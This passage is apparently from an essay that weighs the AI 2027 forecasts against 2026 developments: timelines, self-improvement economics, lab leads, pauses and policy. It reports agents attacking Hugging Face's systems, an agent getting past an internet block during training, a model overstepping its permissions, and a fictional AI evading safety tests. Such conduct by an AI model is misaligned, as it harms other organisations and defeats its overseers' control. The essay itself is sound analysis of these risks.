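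The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The 2025 shift to later dates had led to headlines about an expert postponing the destruction of humanity, which the team tried to correct in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

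### A normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about much more than timing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month, they expect AI to change the world gradually over many years, roughly as electricity and the internet did. They think people adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think AI can't learn in a laboratory to match people at everything, because it would need long feedback from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve.

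If those who expect slow adoption are right, a company whose model is six months better than its rival's has a better product but little other advantage. Armies would take years to trust the model, and nobody would let it run factories. In the scenarios, generals adopt AI sooner because they fear the other country. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues directly against the claims that adoption will be slow and that "speed limits" will hold back progress.

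The two camps later wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Some of them had spent a two-day workshop looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon. The three *AI 2027* writers who signed had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 at the time.

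All the signatories thought AIs might beat human experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. This has started to happen early. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's newest model 62.7% under its standard conditions and 99.9% with extra memory-handling features that OpenAI had designed. The result doesn't favour either camp, because both expected it and Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores are weak evidence of whether an AI can do a job. The signatories also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AIs in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight.

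Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about what happens once AIs do AI research. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of something else, such as real-world data, to hold it back. They admit that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself. The most useful thing for both sides to measure is therefore how much each improvement in AI contributes to further improvements.

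### Does AI research feed itself yet?

Better algorithms produce more capable AIs, which help researchers find better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a first estimate in September of whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no extra researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

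They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1:

- **The return to research.** Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
- **What better algorithms do for capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and get about 6.5.
- **What capability does for research.** This is the extra research effort that comes with one more point on the index, and nobody has measured it well.

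The third quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which is about 9% a point over those 16 points. At 15% a point, the speed-up would have been more than ninefold.

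Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the present return even lower. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the company finds it useful.

Kokotajlo's forecast fits this estimate. He expects the speed-up in coding to rise tenfold in 21 months. At its current rate of 15 points a year, the index would gain about 26 points in that time, so the speed-up would again grow about 9% per point. An automated coder could therefore arrive in 2028 without a self-sustaining loop, as long as the companies keep adding chips and staff. But the explosion that follows in *AI 2027* needs a stronger loop. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even full automation of AI research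 wouldn't guarantee one, because discoveries get harder and experiments need compute that clever AIs can't replace.

It is getting harder to tell whether AI progress has been as fast as the scenarios assumed. METR (2026) pays programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing, half of them without AI, and many no longer want to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment misses the work where AI helps most and understates the speedup. Staff surveys probably overstate it. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete had also nearly reached its ceiling.

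The loop might also speed up only some AI abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, will probably accelerate before messier work does. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A developer could then have an enormous lead in hacking while its AI was still mediocre at politics or running factories. Most of the takeover scenarios require an AI that is good at all three.

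### How large are the leads?

The real race among American companies is closer than the one in *AI 2027* and looks more like the near tie in Veld's variant. One reader of the February grading doubted that anyone was leading, because the companies are good at different things.

Public rankings change quickly. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

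Models that anyone can download have stayed closer to the leading models than Aschenbrenner expected in *Situational Awareness*, where he predicted that they would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions and calls this one the clearest miss. Xiaomi says its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. In Veld's story, Agent-4 appeals to governments that have no strong AI of their own. Those governments could now download a fairly good one without needing the consent of the United States, China or a rogue AI.

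*AI 2027* was more accurate about China. The best Chinese models are about seven months behind on the Epoch index, and AI Futures Project still thinks 12% is a reasonable guess at China's share of the world's compute. But the Chinese government hasn't merged its companies as it does in the story, so there may be several Chinese developers to bargain with.

The value of a two-month lead depends on how strongly algorithmic progress speeds up further progress. Suppose that, with chips and staff held fixed, the efficiency A of a developer's algorithms grows according to dA/dt = cA^ε, so that a 1% rise in A raises the rate of improvement by ε%. Cunningham and colleagues show that the percentage growth rate of A falls over time if ε is below 1, stays constant if ε is exactly 1 and rises if ε is above 1. The table starts from their figure of a threefold improvement each year and shows how many times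 more efficient the leader's algorithms are than those of a rival that is always two months behind.

| Months from the start | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 1.11 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 21 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 11 |

In the last column the formula reaches infinity after about 22 months, much like the curve that titotal criticised. Real progress would hit some limit first, so the final figure shows only the direction. The rest of the table shows why people disagree about the same two-month gap. If the loop is weak, as it seems to be now, a developer loses very little by stopping for two months. If it passes the threshold, those two months could decide who controls the most powerful technology in the world, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could then become large gaps in power. The two cases look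 identical at the start, when a developer has to choose whether to pause.

The rankings also cover only released models, and a developer may keep better ones to itself, as OpenBrain does. To the same reader of the grading, the gap between the models companies used and those they sold seemed to have shrunk to about a month by early 2026. By the autumn, OpenAI had a newer model that it had decided not to sell.

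### Developers that stopped

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee keeps using Agent-4 because its rival is two months behind. In 2026, OpenAI had rivals at least that close and still stopped work on its best models more than once.

OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that it held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. In September an agent bypassed a block on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its "most capable models" and resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models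 after agent bypasses internet curbs*). A few days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Anthropic stopped some work too. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

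These decisions count against the scenarios. OpenAI stopped without a government order, just as Anthropic was overtaking it in a public ranking. But OpenAI had embarrassing and unmistakable evidence that its agents had broken into another company's computers, whereas OpenBrain's committee has only ambiguous test results. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the committee's choice, since the warning came from internal tests, but an AI as careful as Agent-4 would have passed them.

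Anthropic, however, weakened its written policy in February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. When the leading companies are zero to two months apart, a company rarely has a significant lead, so this exception would usually apply. OpenBrain's committee gives nearly the same reason for carrying on.

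In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. No company has yet accepted a limit on its speed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

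Governments have done less than those in the scenarios. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

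Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Unlike in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the two governments have started talking before either has an AI like Agent-4, though they have agreed only to talk.

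The claim that no developer will stop while a rival is close looks false. The weaker claim that competition determines how much a developer stops, and for how long, has held up better. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, Anthropic went on releasing models, and neither company has promised to keep a pause in place while others move ahead. OpenAI's September pause will be a harder test if it lasts until a competitor has something clearly better.

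Slowdowns also make the forecasts harder to check. Since August 2026 AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, after its members realised that some of them had been allowing for government intervention and others hadn't. If no automated coder appears in 2028, critics and the team could disagree about whether the forecasting model was wrong or the pauses caused the delay. Local opposition to data centres may make this even harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because people living nearby opposed them.
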